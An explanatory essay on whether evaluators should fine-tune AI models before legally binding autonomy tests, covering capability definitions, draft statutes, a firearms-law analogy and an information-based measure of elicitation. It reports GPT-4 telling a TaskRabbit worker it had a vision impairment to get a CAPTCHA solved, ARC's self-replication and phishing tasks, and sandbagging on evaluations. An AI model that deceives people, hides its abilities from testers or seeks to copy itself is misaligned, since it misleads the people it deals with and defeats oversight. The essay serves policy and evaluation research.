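# Fine-tuning an AI model on agentic tasks before a legal autonomy test

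## Autonomy tests and fine-tuning

An autonomy test is a set of multi-step tasks that an AI model works through without human help, such as configuring a rented server or repairing a fault in a large program. The score is usually the share of tasks the model completes. A statute sets a threshold for that score and attaches a legal consequence to crossing it, such as a licence requirement or heavier liability for harm.

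Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. Evaluators can fine-tune a model on practice tasks before they score it, which may raise the score substantially. This is a choice of method in research, but it is more problematic in a legal test, because a developer could lose the right to sell a product over the higher score. The increase might reflect ability the model already had or ability the fine-tuning added.

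Developers have published results from tasks of this kind since 2023, with no legal threshold attached. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports tests of autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability of a model to copy itself to new machines and obtain the resources to keep running. GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials. In most of them it completed individual steps, such as creating login keys or getting into a virtual machine, but failed to finish the task. A few runs passed the automatic grader, but people who read them found that they had failed. In one, the model had set up a web server with the right interface but no language model behind it. Yet GPT-4o could solve 95% of OpenAI's coding interview problems when given 100 tries at each. Fine-tuning might narrow this gap between having the component skills and completing a whole task.

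That score of zero had no legal effect. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor a 2025 US Senate bill on AI testing sets an autonomy score that would determine a model's status. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the Commission may designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk after an overall assessment, in which the model's "level of autonomy" is one of several criteria. The Senate bill would require federal testing of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists loss of control among the outcomes the tests would examine. The summary in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for deploying such a model without taking part at no less than $1,000,000 a day, but the fine would not depend on how the model would have scored.

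### Why a line between tools and agents needs a test

The case for such a score is strongest in proposals that would keep most AI legal and restrict one kind. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst danger comes from systems that combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). A system that lacks one of these is easier to manage. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a highly capable general system is "passive" if it mostly supplies information and leaves its user to act. Aguirre calls controllable systems of these kinds "Tool AI" and thinks they could provide almost everything people want from the technology.

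Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems strong in all three properties, which means they would pay for harm whether or not anyone can prove fault. Developers who can show that their system is weak, narrow or passive would stay under the ordinary fault-based rules. Aguirre also proposes risk tiers. For a model strong in two of the properties, the developer would register the training with a national authority and, before deployment, submit to independent audits and present a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a permitted level. For a model strong in all three, the authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training starts.

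If a model is already general and at expert level, only a finding about its autonomy moves it from one tier to the next. Its developer therefore has a strong incentive to call it passive, and somebody has to check that claim. Computing power is a poor check because, as Aguirre points out, it is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He keeps a cap on computing power as a backstop but bases the tiers below that cap on what a system can do.

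Aguirre's definitions already take some account of fine-tuning. To count as passive, a system must be very limited in its ability to act alone "even under modest modification". Strong autonomy covers a system that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks, as well as one that already performs them. This fits his worry, in a footnote, that it may be hard to create a very general and capable AI that nobody could easily turn autonomous. He leaves the definitions, including how much modification counts as modest, to later standards work by companies, NGOs and government agencies, but an evaluator with a budget and a deadline needs a more precise standard than "easily".

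### What fine-tuning changes

A modern AI model consists mostly of billions, sometimes trillions, of numbers called weights, which determine its output for a given input. Training, as Aguirre describes it, starts from a numerical measure of how well the model does at some task. The training algorithm works out which small changes to the weights would improve that measure most, makes them, and repeats this a huge number of times. Developers don't write skills into the weights by hand and can't reliably identify them by inspecting the weights, which is much of the reason for testing models.

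In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, normally uses far less data, and works by the same small adjustments to the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples to imitate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a general-purpose model that developers train further on a large collection of radiological images. For an agent, a model that takes actions as well as answering questions, the examples are demonstrations of tasks done correctly. One demonstration might contain the instruction, the first command, the computer's reply, the second command, and so on until the job is finished. Training makes the model more likely to produce the demonstrated action at each point.

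Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples. The model attempts a task, producing a full record of its actions and observations called a trajectory. A grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, grading doesn't require people. If every attempt scores zero, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

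Neither method has to change all the weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify their effect. In a common version, low-rank adaptation, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights (about 16.8 million numbers) is the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together these hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original. Training so few numbers makes fine-tuning feasible for a small evaluation team, and for many others who hold the weights. The original weights also stay unchanged, so whoever added the extra numbers can remove them.

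An evaluator can improve a model's prompts and scaffolding without changing its weights. Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model. Scaffolding is the ordinary software around the model that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and keeps notes during long tasks.

Small changes in a model's weights can greatly change its autonomy score, because errors compound over long tasks. Aguirre calculates that a model needs about 97% reliability at each step to complete a 20-step task roughly half the time (0.97^20 is about 0.54). At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. If fine-tuning only stopped the model from garbling commands, and this raised its reliability per step from 90% to 97%, its score would rise from 12% to 54% even though it had learned little. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the model never recovers from a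 mistake. Neither assumption holds for real agents, so the exact figures mean little, but a modest gain per step can still produce a large gain per task.

The choice of training tasks therefore matters. Training tasks supply the demonstrations or attempts that change the model's weights. Evaluators use development tasks to adjust the procedure, such as how long to train and which scaffolding to use, and test tasks only for the final score. If they train on the test tasks, or keep adjusting the procedure until the model does well on them, a high score may mean only that the model has memorised answers or that the procedure fits those particular tasks. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests advanced models for autonomous capabilities, bases its guidelines for evaluators on the split between development and test tasks. The guidelines are for elicitation, which makes a model show ability it already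 has, not for training that teaches it new abilities.

### The GPT-4 assessment of 2023

The 2023 assessment of GPT-4 showed what is missing when a model is tested without fine-tuning. Before releasing the model, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, to investigate whether GPT-4 could replicate on its own and acquire resources. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money and an account with a language model provider, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust.

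The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces on its current server. In another task, GPT-4 had to get a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Overall, ARC judged the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication.

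ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which had a longer context (the amount of text that a model can take in at once) and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI disclosed both restrictions in its *GPT-4 System Card*. It conceded that fine-tuning for the task could change performance, and said that ARC would still have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgement" was possible. OpenAI also put custom fine-tuning outside the scope of the card, and concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating by itself.

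The word "probably" is important here because ARC had, in effect, only an as-supplied score, the test score of the model as the developer hands it over. It had no fine-tuned score, the test score of the same model after the evaluators' own training. Its result was real evidence about one program built around early versions of GPT-4, but much weaker evidence about what somebody could have made of the model with some demonstrations and a week of training. Aguirre lists GPT-4 among the systems without strong autonomy. He may well be right, but his definition includes what a system can easily become, and ARC had no way to test that.

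ARC's evaluation team became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023. A fuller study from the same month, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), covers four agents and 12 tasks, and again warns that the results set no upper limit on what fine-tuned models can do. It contains a little evidence about fine-tuning. The released GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned for helpfulness and harmlessness, completed a few more of the tasks than the early version did. The evaluators offered this only as a possible example of training that raises autonomy. Their caution seems right, since the released model's longer context could explain some of the difference. Access also remains an issue. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

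In 2023 no licence depended on the answer. Under a statute with a threshold, the hard case is a model that scores below the threshold as supplied and above it after fine-tuning. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a model scores 20% as supplied and 60% after the evaluators train it. The regulator will argue that the model already had the ability but did not show it in the developer's version. The developer will answer that the evaluators' training created the ability. Either could be right, and nobody can tell which from the two scores alone. A legislature therefore needs to know what a fine-tuned score is evidence of. If it is evidence of something a regulator should act on, the legislature also needs to know what limits on the training data, the amount of training and the similarity between training and test tasks would make it fair to hold a developer to that score.

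## Which capability the law should measure

A statute might restrict AI models "capable of autonomous action" without making clear what "capable" means. On the narrowest reading, it covers only what the model does as supplied. A wider reading adds what other people could make the model do with limited effort, by writing better scaffolding or fine-tuning it. The word could also cover abilities the model already has but that sandbagging hides on a test. Sandbagging means scoring below one's real ability, and either the model or its developer may be responsible for it.

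A developer's legal duties can depend on which kind of capability the law measures. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a developer must register any model that can complete 30 of them and obtain a licence for any that can complete 50. Suppose also that a model completes 20 as supplied. It could complete another 20, but its developer trained it to give up whenever a task looks like part of an official test. A small company could raise the total to 60 with a few hundred demonstrations and a week of rented computing time. If the law counts only supplied capability, the model scores 20 and the developer doesn't have to register it or obtain a licence. If the law also counts concealed capability, the model scores 40 and the developer must register it. If the law counts reachable capability, which is what others could get from the model with limited effort, the model scores 60 and the developer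 needs a licence.

Customers can't always reach a model's highest score. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only a chat service, customers with clever prompts might get the same model to complete 25 tasks. The developer would then have to register the model for its concealed capability, even though no customer could get it to complete 30.

Supplied capability is attractive to a court because the developer knows which version it has to answer for, and nobody can accuse the evaluator of tampering. But a developer could easily game this measure by skipping the last stage of training, selling a model that completes 20 tasks, and leaving customers to finish the training with demonstrations from somebody else.

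### The argument for fine-tuning

The argument for letting evaluators fine-tune is that the law should measure reachable capability, meaning behaviour people can get from a model with limited effort. It also assumes that real people can fine-tune the model and that the evaluator's training is a fair substitute for theirs. If all of this is true, a test without fine-tuning measures the wrong capability. How much of it is true depends heavily on the model.

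The law should count behaviour that a model could learn through further fine-tuning, because an agent that breaks into hospital computers does the same damage whether the original developer or a later user trained it to work through long tasks. Aguirre's definition of a passive system relies on much the same reasoning.

The phrase "can be made to" has no built-in limit on effort. With enough data and computing power, anyone can turn any model into an agent, since they could discard the weights and train new ones. Even with a sensible limit, almost any strong model might count as autonomous. If a week's work could make every general, highly capable model autonomous, a law intended to leave tools alone would restrict nearly all the powerful ones.

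This worry is serious but limited in scope. Developers already sell their strongest general models as agents, and those models would score high on the test without further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the test result mainly for models offered as passive, such as a chat-only product or a model straight from pre-training. If a week of cheap training turns such a model into a competent agent, its passivity wasn't protecting anyone, and a regulator would want to know that.

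Still, the limit on effort determines which models the law restricts, so the legislature should set it openly. A limit of one week and $10,000 would restrict far fewer models than one of six months and $10 million. It would also help to compare the agent a team can build from the new model with the one it could build from a model that is already free to download. If the two are equally good, restricting the new model prevents little.

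### Who can actually fine-tune the model

Anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights, meaning weights that the developer has published for download, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in a report on such models. NTIA's *Glossary* notes that users can remove superficial safeguards from open models, customise them, and run them with more permissions than the developer intended. The developer can't recall the weights, so people will be able to apply new training methods to models that have already been released.

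If the developer keeps the weights and offers no way to train them, customers can change only the prompts and the scaffolding, so an evaluator who fine-tunes the model measures a capability that customers can't reach. The developer's staff can still fine-tune it. This hardly matters if the law regulates only sales and the developer has to submit each retrained version for a new test before selling it. It matters a great deal if the law restricts development or internal use, because the people who already hold the weights can most easily make an autonomous version.

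Fine-tuning interfaces fall between these cases. They let a customer upload examples and have the developer train a private copy of the model, which the customer can use without ever holding its weights. The developer can reject suspicious data, cap the amount of training and close the account. An evaluator who wants to know what capability customers can reach should therefore train through the same interface, with the same screening and caps, because training the weights directly would overstate that capability. The result is valid only while those restrictions remain, so a developer that loosens them should expect another test.

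Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use it as if it were an open model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act, describes one possible kind of thief. It defines "non-state external threats" as operations by attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the target. People who can steal weights from a leading AI company can very probably also fine-tune the model, or hire someone who can.

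So the risk of theft is a reason to fine-tune closed models before scoring them, but its strength depends on how likely theft is. A developer with excellent security could reasonably object to a licence requirement based entirely on what thieves might do, especially when the law could require good security instead. This objection is much weaker coming from a developer with poor security.

Another option is to regulate whoever modifies the model. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, has proposed an "application licence" for developers who build on an approved model, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability. This could work for companies that buy fine-tuning as a service, because regulators can identify them. It would do little about people who steal a model or use open weights anonymously, and those are the cases in which regulators most need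 to know in advance what the model could become capable of.

### Whether the evaluator is a fair substitute

AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The people who might misuse the model aren't available for testing, so the developer replaces them with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous. Clymer calls this human-bounding elicitation, and it covers fine-tuning as well as prompting and scaffolding.

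If the deployment stays fixed, the substitution depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. Clymer gives the example of a red team, a group that plays the attackers, with 100 full-time contractors. It outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. The team isn't more competent than the whole open-source community, but it can read everything the community publishes, so it should keep up with lone attackers who depend on the same publications.

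The comparison gets harder once methods improve, because a developer probably can't construct an adversary that represents the entire machine learning research community. Clymer proposes forecasting improvements or repeating the evaluation as fine-tuning and scaffolding advance. Repeating it works while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can still respond to a bad result. With open weights, the regulator can repeat the test but can't undo the release. A score for an open model therefore needs a forecast or a safety margin to account for methods not yet invented.

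The evaluator can also be much weaker or stronger than the people it stands in for. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the attackers in its definition may spend several months on the theft alone. An evaluator working to that minimum could easily miss what a patient thief would find. Conversely, an evaluator with unpublished training data and help from the developer's best engineers might reach a score that no outsider could. If the law is about what outsiders can do, the developer could fairly ask the regulator to disregard that score. The law or its regulations should specify the kind of person whose budget, data and access the evaluator should match.

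### A separate reason to fine-tune

Clymer distinguishes this from generalization-bounding elicitation, which bounds what the model might do by itself. Some input in real use might trigger dangerous behaviour that never appeared in the test. For instance, a sandbagging model could fail the evaluation and then perform at full strength in deployment. The evaluator therefore needs a substitute that behaves at least as dangerously as the original model might in deployment.

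Fine-tuning on the tested skill is one way to produce that substitute. If the model also underperforms on the training tasks, and training penalises this, it may stop underperforming on the test tasks too. Clymer calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", but the purpose of the fine-tuning is enough to change the legal argument in two ways.

An evaluator looking for concealed ability in a closed model doesn't need to show that a customer or thief could fine-tune it. The evaluator fine-tunes the model only to find out what it can already do, so even perfect security would not be a reason to skip the training.

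The two standards also treat new skills differently. If the law counts reachable capability, it hardly matters whether the model already had a skill or learned it during a cheap week of training, because an outsider could get the same agent either way. If the law counts concealed capability, only skills the model already had count. In the invented example, the move from 20 tasks to 40 reveals ability the model had, and the move from 40 to 60 adds ability it lacked. An evaluator who reports only the 60 has mixed the two. For a closed model with secure weights and no fine-tuning interface, the defensible figure is 40, though the equivalent figure for a real model would be much harder to determine.

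A statute therefore has to state why it permits fine-tuning. If it limits training to an attacker's budget, the training might not be enough to overcome persistent sandbagging. A training run large enough to overcome it might teach the model things that no attacker could have taught it.

### Legal wording that reaches modified models

Some legal texts have covered more than the model as supplied. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a category of large general models that pose serious security risks. The definition covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks, such as evading human control through deception. A model stayed in the category even if the version for end users had safeguards. The definition therefore included reachable capability, but the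 order did not say what counted as "easily" modified. Its reporting duties relied on interim thresholds of computing power, so officials could apply them without deciding that.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used almost the same phrase in September 2026, when they announced a US bill to ban superintelligent AI. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence partly as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities at or above human level across a broad range of tasks. They had not released the full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

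The summary's alternative definition covers systems with sufficient capabilities to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", but it doesn't mention modification. This omission is awkward for an autonomy test, which measures something much closer to planning and carrying out a long project than to general cognitive ability. If a statute kept this difference between the definitions, a developer could argue that Congress meant the alternative one to cover only what a system can do without modification. An opponent could reply that "capabilities" already includes latent ones. A drafter could avoid the dispute by using the same wording about modification in both definitions.

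ControlAI drafted the British bill of the same month, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it to Parliament. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because of its capabilities to neutralise, displace or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes nearly identical wording from the bill Sobel introduced. The main definition does not mention modification, so "can" might or might not cover what a system could do after a week of fine-tuning.

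The draft's list of "precursor skills" is closer to an autonomy test. These skills include attacking computer systems and obtaining money. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", with no meaningful human direction over the important steps. A person who only supplies resources or carries out the system's instructions doesn't count as directing it. Regulations could also set evaluation methods and thresholds, and the results would be evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a skill had materially improved.

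But the draft could make fine-tuning by an evaluator a crime. It prohibits activities designed to facilitate the development of superintelligence, including those designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. An evaluator who trains a model on demonstrations of earning money independently, to see how far it gets, seems to be doing that. Doing the work as an adjunct to research for other purposes would be no defence, and the prohibition also applies to government bodies. The evaluator could argue that the aim was to measure the skill, or that training which only reveals an existing ability doesn't improve it. But the maximum sentence is life imprisonment, so few evaluators would want to rely on either argument.

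The British draft lets inspectors "operate, test and interact with" a system but gives them no express power to train it. The US Senate bill of 2025 would at least make developers hand over model weights on request, Biometric Update reported. An express exemption for authorised evaluators would fix the British draft, but it may never matter, because *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill and that it was unlikely to become law.

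The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July, accounts for modification without scoring autonomy. It defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. A model below that threshold falls outside the definition, however easily someone could turn it into an agent.

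The bill does, however, address the risk that new access can create. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as releasing the weights or opening a new fine-tuning capability. Unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident. Each of these events changes who can fine-tune the model, so each is a sensible time for a new autonomy test. Giving a third party access primarily for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer could share a model for testing without triggering the duties that come with release.

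The EU code is the most explicit about method. The European Commission text defines model elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance a model's capabilities" and related properties, so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range of these "that can likely be attained". This is broader than elicitation in the strict sense, because the capabilities a model can likely attain may include some it has yet to learn.

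Appendix 3.2 of the code requires developers who sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and names fine-tuning among the methods. The techniques must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing, such as sandbagging. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant "misuse actors" and the scaffolding and tools expected in normal use. The appendix thus covers all three readings of "capable": what the model does in expected use, what hostile people could get from it, and what it conceals.

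The code's duty to match misuse actors would need the most adaptation for an autonomy law. It suits cases such as a criminal seeking help with a cyberattack, but is less suited to a model escaping control without anyone misusing it. For that danger, the law would have to rely more on the duty to minimise sandbagging. The code also applies to models that the AI Act already treats as posing systemic risk. A high score after fine-tuning can oblige the developer to add safeguards, but it doesn't determine whether the model belongs in the regulated class, and EU law has separate rules on when a modified model counts as a new one. A statute with an autonomy threshold would rely much more on the same score.

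### What "readily" means in firearms law

None of these texts gives a measure of "easily", but US regulators have defined a very similar word, "readily", in firearms law. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile, including starter guns, which normally fire blanks. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, the ATF, added a general definition of "readily" to its regulations at 27 CFR 478.11. The process must be "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest. The definition listed eight factors: time, ease, expertise, equipment, availability of parts, expense, scope (how much of the object has to change) and feasibility (whether the process would damage or destroy it).

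The same 2022 rule applied the Act to kits of parts that buyers assemble into guns. The Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The majority relied on a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which somebody who had never seen one before had made into a gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and publicly available videos. That was no harder than converting a starter gun, which the Act names, so the kit counted too. The Court decided only that the rule was valid on its face, because some kits clearly qualified, and left less complete kits for later cases.

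A law on AI could borrow many of these factors. Time and expense would be the length and cost of a fine-tuning run, equipment would be the processors it needs, and availability of parts would be the availability of demonstrations and scaffolding. Scope could mean the amount of further training compared with the original run. Feasibility is worth keeping too, because training on agentic tasks might damage a model's other abilities and leave it a worse agent than its score suggests. An evaluator who records the hours, money, staff and materials behind a fine-tuned score would give a court evidence comparable to the 21 minutes.

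The comparison fails in several places, though. Whether a gun fires is close to a yes-or-no question, but autonomy scores of 49% and 51% fall into different categories only because a legislature put the threshold between them. Converting a model also gets easier over time much faster than converting a gun. Twenty-one minutes is still a fair estimate for the same kit a few years later, but a fine-tuning run that takes an expert a month today may take a beginner a day once somebody publishes a better method. For this reason, a finding that a model is not readily convertible should probably expire.

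A more important difference between gun kits and open-weight models is that fine-tuning can be copied. Every buyer of a gun kit has to repeat the work, so it makes sense to ask how much skill an ordinary buyer needs. But once one expert has fine-tuned an open-weight model and posted the small set of added weights online, anyone who has the original model need only download them. For open weights, the law should therefore consider the most capable person likely to publish the result, while for a fine-tuning interface the ordinary customer may be the right standard.

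The hardest difference to deal with is what the evaluator adds. The person who built the gun in 21 minutes used common tools on parts that came in the box, but an evaluator who trains a model on 500 expert demonstrations also adds information, which may be what the model lacked. If similar demonstrations are free to download, the evaluator has shown what others can easily achieve. If specialists spent months writing them in secret, the score may reflect the specialists' skill more than the model's.

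## Elicited and taught capability

If a model completes 20 of 100 tasks before an evaluator trains it on 500 expert demonstrations and 60 afterward, the training may have elicited ability the model already had or taught it ability it lacked. A law on concealed capability depends on this distinction. The distinction is still useful under a law on reachable capability, because outsiders can probably elicit an existing ability with less data and computing power than they would need to teach a new one.

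Two models' scores could both rise from 20 to 60 after the same training for different reasons. One might already have been able to administer a server, but put its commands inside polite explanations that the scaffolding couldn't parse until the demonstrations corrected the format. The other might never have learned half the commands before the demonstrations taught them. To tell these models apart, an evaluator needs evidence about how the training went or about what the supplied model does when given more attempts.

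### What it means for a model to have an ability

The best-known philosophical account of ability is the conditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes it roughly as the view that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This explains why failing to do something doesn't prove inability. A pianist who refuses to play can still play, and a model that ignores a task may still be able to do it.

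It is less clear what trying means for a model. Philosophers who have adapted the analysis to language models count an output as an attempt at a task if that best explains the output, which avoids the question of whether the model wants anything. They check the explanation by changing the input. If a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but not when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would fail the first check. An evaluator could run similar checks on an autonomy test by renaming the server and rewording the instructions. A model that has only memorised a series of commands will probably keep typing the old name.

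On this account, a model has an ability if its attempts reliably succeed with some combination of prompt and scaffolding. Fine-tuning doesn't fit easily into that definition. A new prompt leaves the model unchanged, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly speaking there are now two models and the success belongs to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related idea, "narrow" abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal constitution. Exact duplicates must therefore share their narrow abilities, but a model and its fine-tuned version are not exact duplicates.

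Having an ability therefore can't mean that one would succeed after training. If it did, almost every model would have almost every ability, and every healthy baby could speak Finnish. But success after training can still be evidence that the ability was already there. If a woman gets on a bicycle for the first time in 20 years and rides it after five minutes' practice, she could probably ride all along, but if she needs two weeks of lessons, she probably couldn't. Likewise, the less fine-tuning a model needs to succeed, the stronger the evidence that it already had the ability.

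The conditional analysis also has a well-known weakness. It credits someone with an ability if she would be certain to succeed if she tried, even when she is unable to try, which seems odd. A developer might raise this objection about a model whose safety training is so thorough that no prompt gets it to attempt a break-in. But if a little fine-tuning restores the attempts and they succeed, a law on concealed capability should count the ability as present, because the purpose of such a law is to find abilities of this kind.

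### Counting the information a model takes from training

Loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a more useful measure of "very little fine-tuning" than the number of examples, because a model may learn nothing from the last 90 of 100 examples. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 2, its loss on that answer is 1 bit. At a probability of 1 in 32, the loss is 5 bits, since 32 is 2^5. The loss is also roughly the length of the shortest message that would tell someone the answer if they had the model's predictions.

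*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning. In its setup, Alice has questions with answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have a copy of the same model. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, and both train their copies on it. She then sends the second answer, which should take fewer bits if the model learned something useful from the first, and they continue until Bob has all the answers. The total length of her messages is the sum of the model's losses on each example just before it trains on that example.

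Part of that total is unpredictability that remains even after training. To remove it, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. The remainder is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (L1 + L2 + … + Ln) − n × Ltest

Here n is the number of training examples, L1 is the loss on the first example before the model has learned from it, and Ltest is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

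Suppose a model trains on 100 examples, and its loss starts at 5 bits per example and ends at 1. If the loss drops to 1 after the first three examples, the losses add up to 3 × 5 + 97 × 1 = 112 bits. Subtracting the final loss of 1 bit for each of the 100 examples gives an EDL of 12 bits. If the loss instead falls evenly over all 100 examples, the sum is about 300 bits and the EDL about 200. With the same starting and final losses, the second model took about 17 times as much information from its training. Donoway and colleagues interpret a large improvement with a small EDL as a sign of elicitation, and a large EDL as a sign of teaching.

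They also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. In their simplified picture of teaching, a task depends on many separate concepts, and the model has to see each at least once. The first few examples improve its predictions very little because most concepts are still missing. With 50 concepts, each worth 4 bits, their formula gives an EDL of 0.35 bits per example for 10 examples, 1.2 bits for 90 and 0.4 bits for 500. In the quick case above, where the model needs only three examples, the figures for the same three sizes are 1.2, 0.13 and 0.02 bits. EDL per example rises before it falls when the model has much to learn, but falls from the start when there is little to learn.

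An evaluator who chooses the wrong training set sizes could miss the difference between elicitation and teaching. Even in the quick case, EDL per example rises from zero with two examples to 4 bits with three, which looks like the start of teaching. Both curves rise and then fall, but they peak at different numbers of examples.

The experimental support for EDL is good, but none of the tasks tested is much like running a server for several hours. Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, using language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (individual weights). When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, the information it needed to learn a task that used the skill fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is strong evidence that EDL responds to what a model already knows. When they shuffled the training answers at random,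 EDL fell almost to zero, as it should, because memorising random answers doesn't help with new questions. *Bits That Count* (2026) extends the work to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and reports that a single example was sometimes enough to elicit an ability.

The multiplication experiment also shows how an evaluator could produce a misleadingly low figure. An evaluator who taught a model a skill in one training run, then counted only the bits from a second run, would report the skill as elicited when it had been taught. The count therefore has to include every training run after the model was supplied.

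### Where the bit count goes wrong

A high EDL can come from learning something trivial. In Donoway and colleagues' simplified account of format learning, a model must learn both the layout of its answers and their content. If the layout takes 100 examples to learn and accounts for 4 bits of loss at the start, it contributes about 100 × 4 / 2 = 200 bits to the EDL. That matches the slow case above, although the model has learned only how to present what it already knew.

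Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, not the words around it. This is easy in arithmetic but much harder with an agent, because the format of a command is part of its substance. A command with one misplaced quotation mark fails. Demonstrations also contain the expert's habits, such as a favourite text editor. Learning to predict those habits raises a model's EDL without helping it complete more tasks.

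A low EDL can also mislead. Donoway and colleagues describe a model choosing among eight equally likely rules when it sees an example that fits only one of them. The model had given the example's answer a probability of 1 in 8, so its loss was 3 bits, and it makes no mistakes afterwards. They use this to illustrate elicitation, in which the model already has eight skills and the example shows it which to use.

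They also suggest that a yes-or-no answer could add only 1 bit to the EDL while resolving all 3 bits of uncertainty about the rule. This is wrong for the ideal learner they describe. If only one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes", then a "yes" is surprising enough to add the full 3 bits. Their formal result assumes that exactly one rule fits the example and that equal numbers of rules predict each possible answer, but both can be true only if there are as many possible answers as rules. The mistake barely affects their wider argument, because 3 bits is still very little information.

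A more serious problem for a legal test is that new knowledge can also be tiny. Suppose every task requires the same four-digit code to unlock a server, and the code appears in every demonstration. There are 10,000 possible codes, so the model's loss is about 13 bits the first time and could be close to zero after that. The EDL is then about 13 bits, hardly more than in the quick case, even though the model could not have known the code beforehand. Its score might jump from 0 to 60. Real tasks contain plenty of facts like this, such as the address of a working download site or a command that changed last month. EDL measures how much a model learned, so it can be low even when the model lacked that knowledge and needed it.

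Rare skills cause a similar difficulty. In another of Donoway and colleagues' examples, a rule contributes to the average improvement in proportion to how often it applies. A skill that saves 1 bit on 2% of the examples improves the average by only 0.02 bits, but if that skill is recovering from a lost connection, it may determine whether the agent finishes a long task.

EDL also depends on the training method, which is probably its greatest weakness as a legal criterion. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. In the quick case, if a lower rate meant that the loss fell after 30 examples instead of three, the EDL would be 120 bits instead of 12, with the same supplied model and data. They regard this dependence as a feature, because some methods do extract information more efficiently, and they advise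 researchers to keep the method fixed when they compare models.

In a licensing dispute, the developer would have a reason to prefer the method that gives 120 bits. But the lower figure is better evidence about the model because it shows that 12 bits were enough, unless the evaluator had already tuned that method on very similar tasks. In that case, its settings can contain information about the tasks that isn't counted. A regulation could require one standard method, although it might suit some companies' models better than others. The method would also have to be supervised fine-tuning, because the present theory doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

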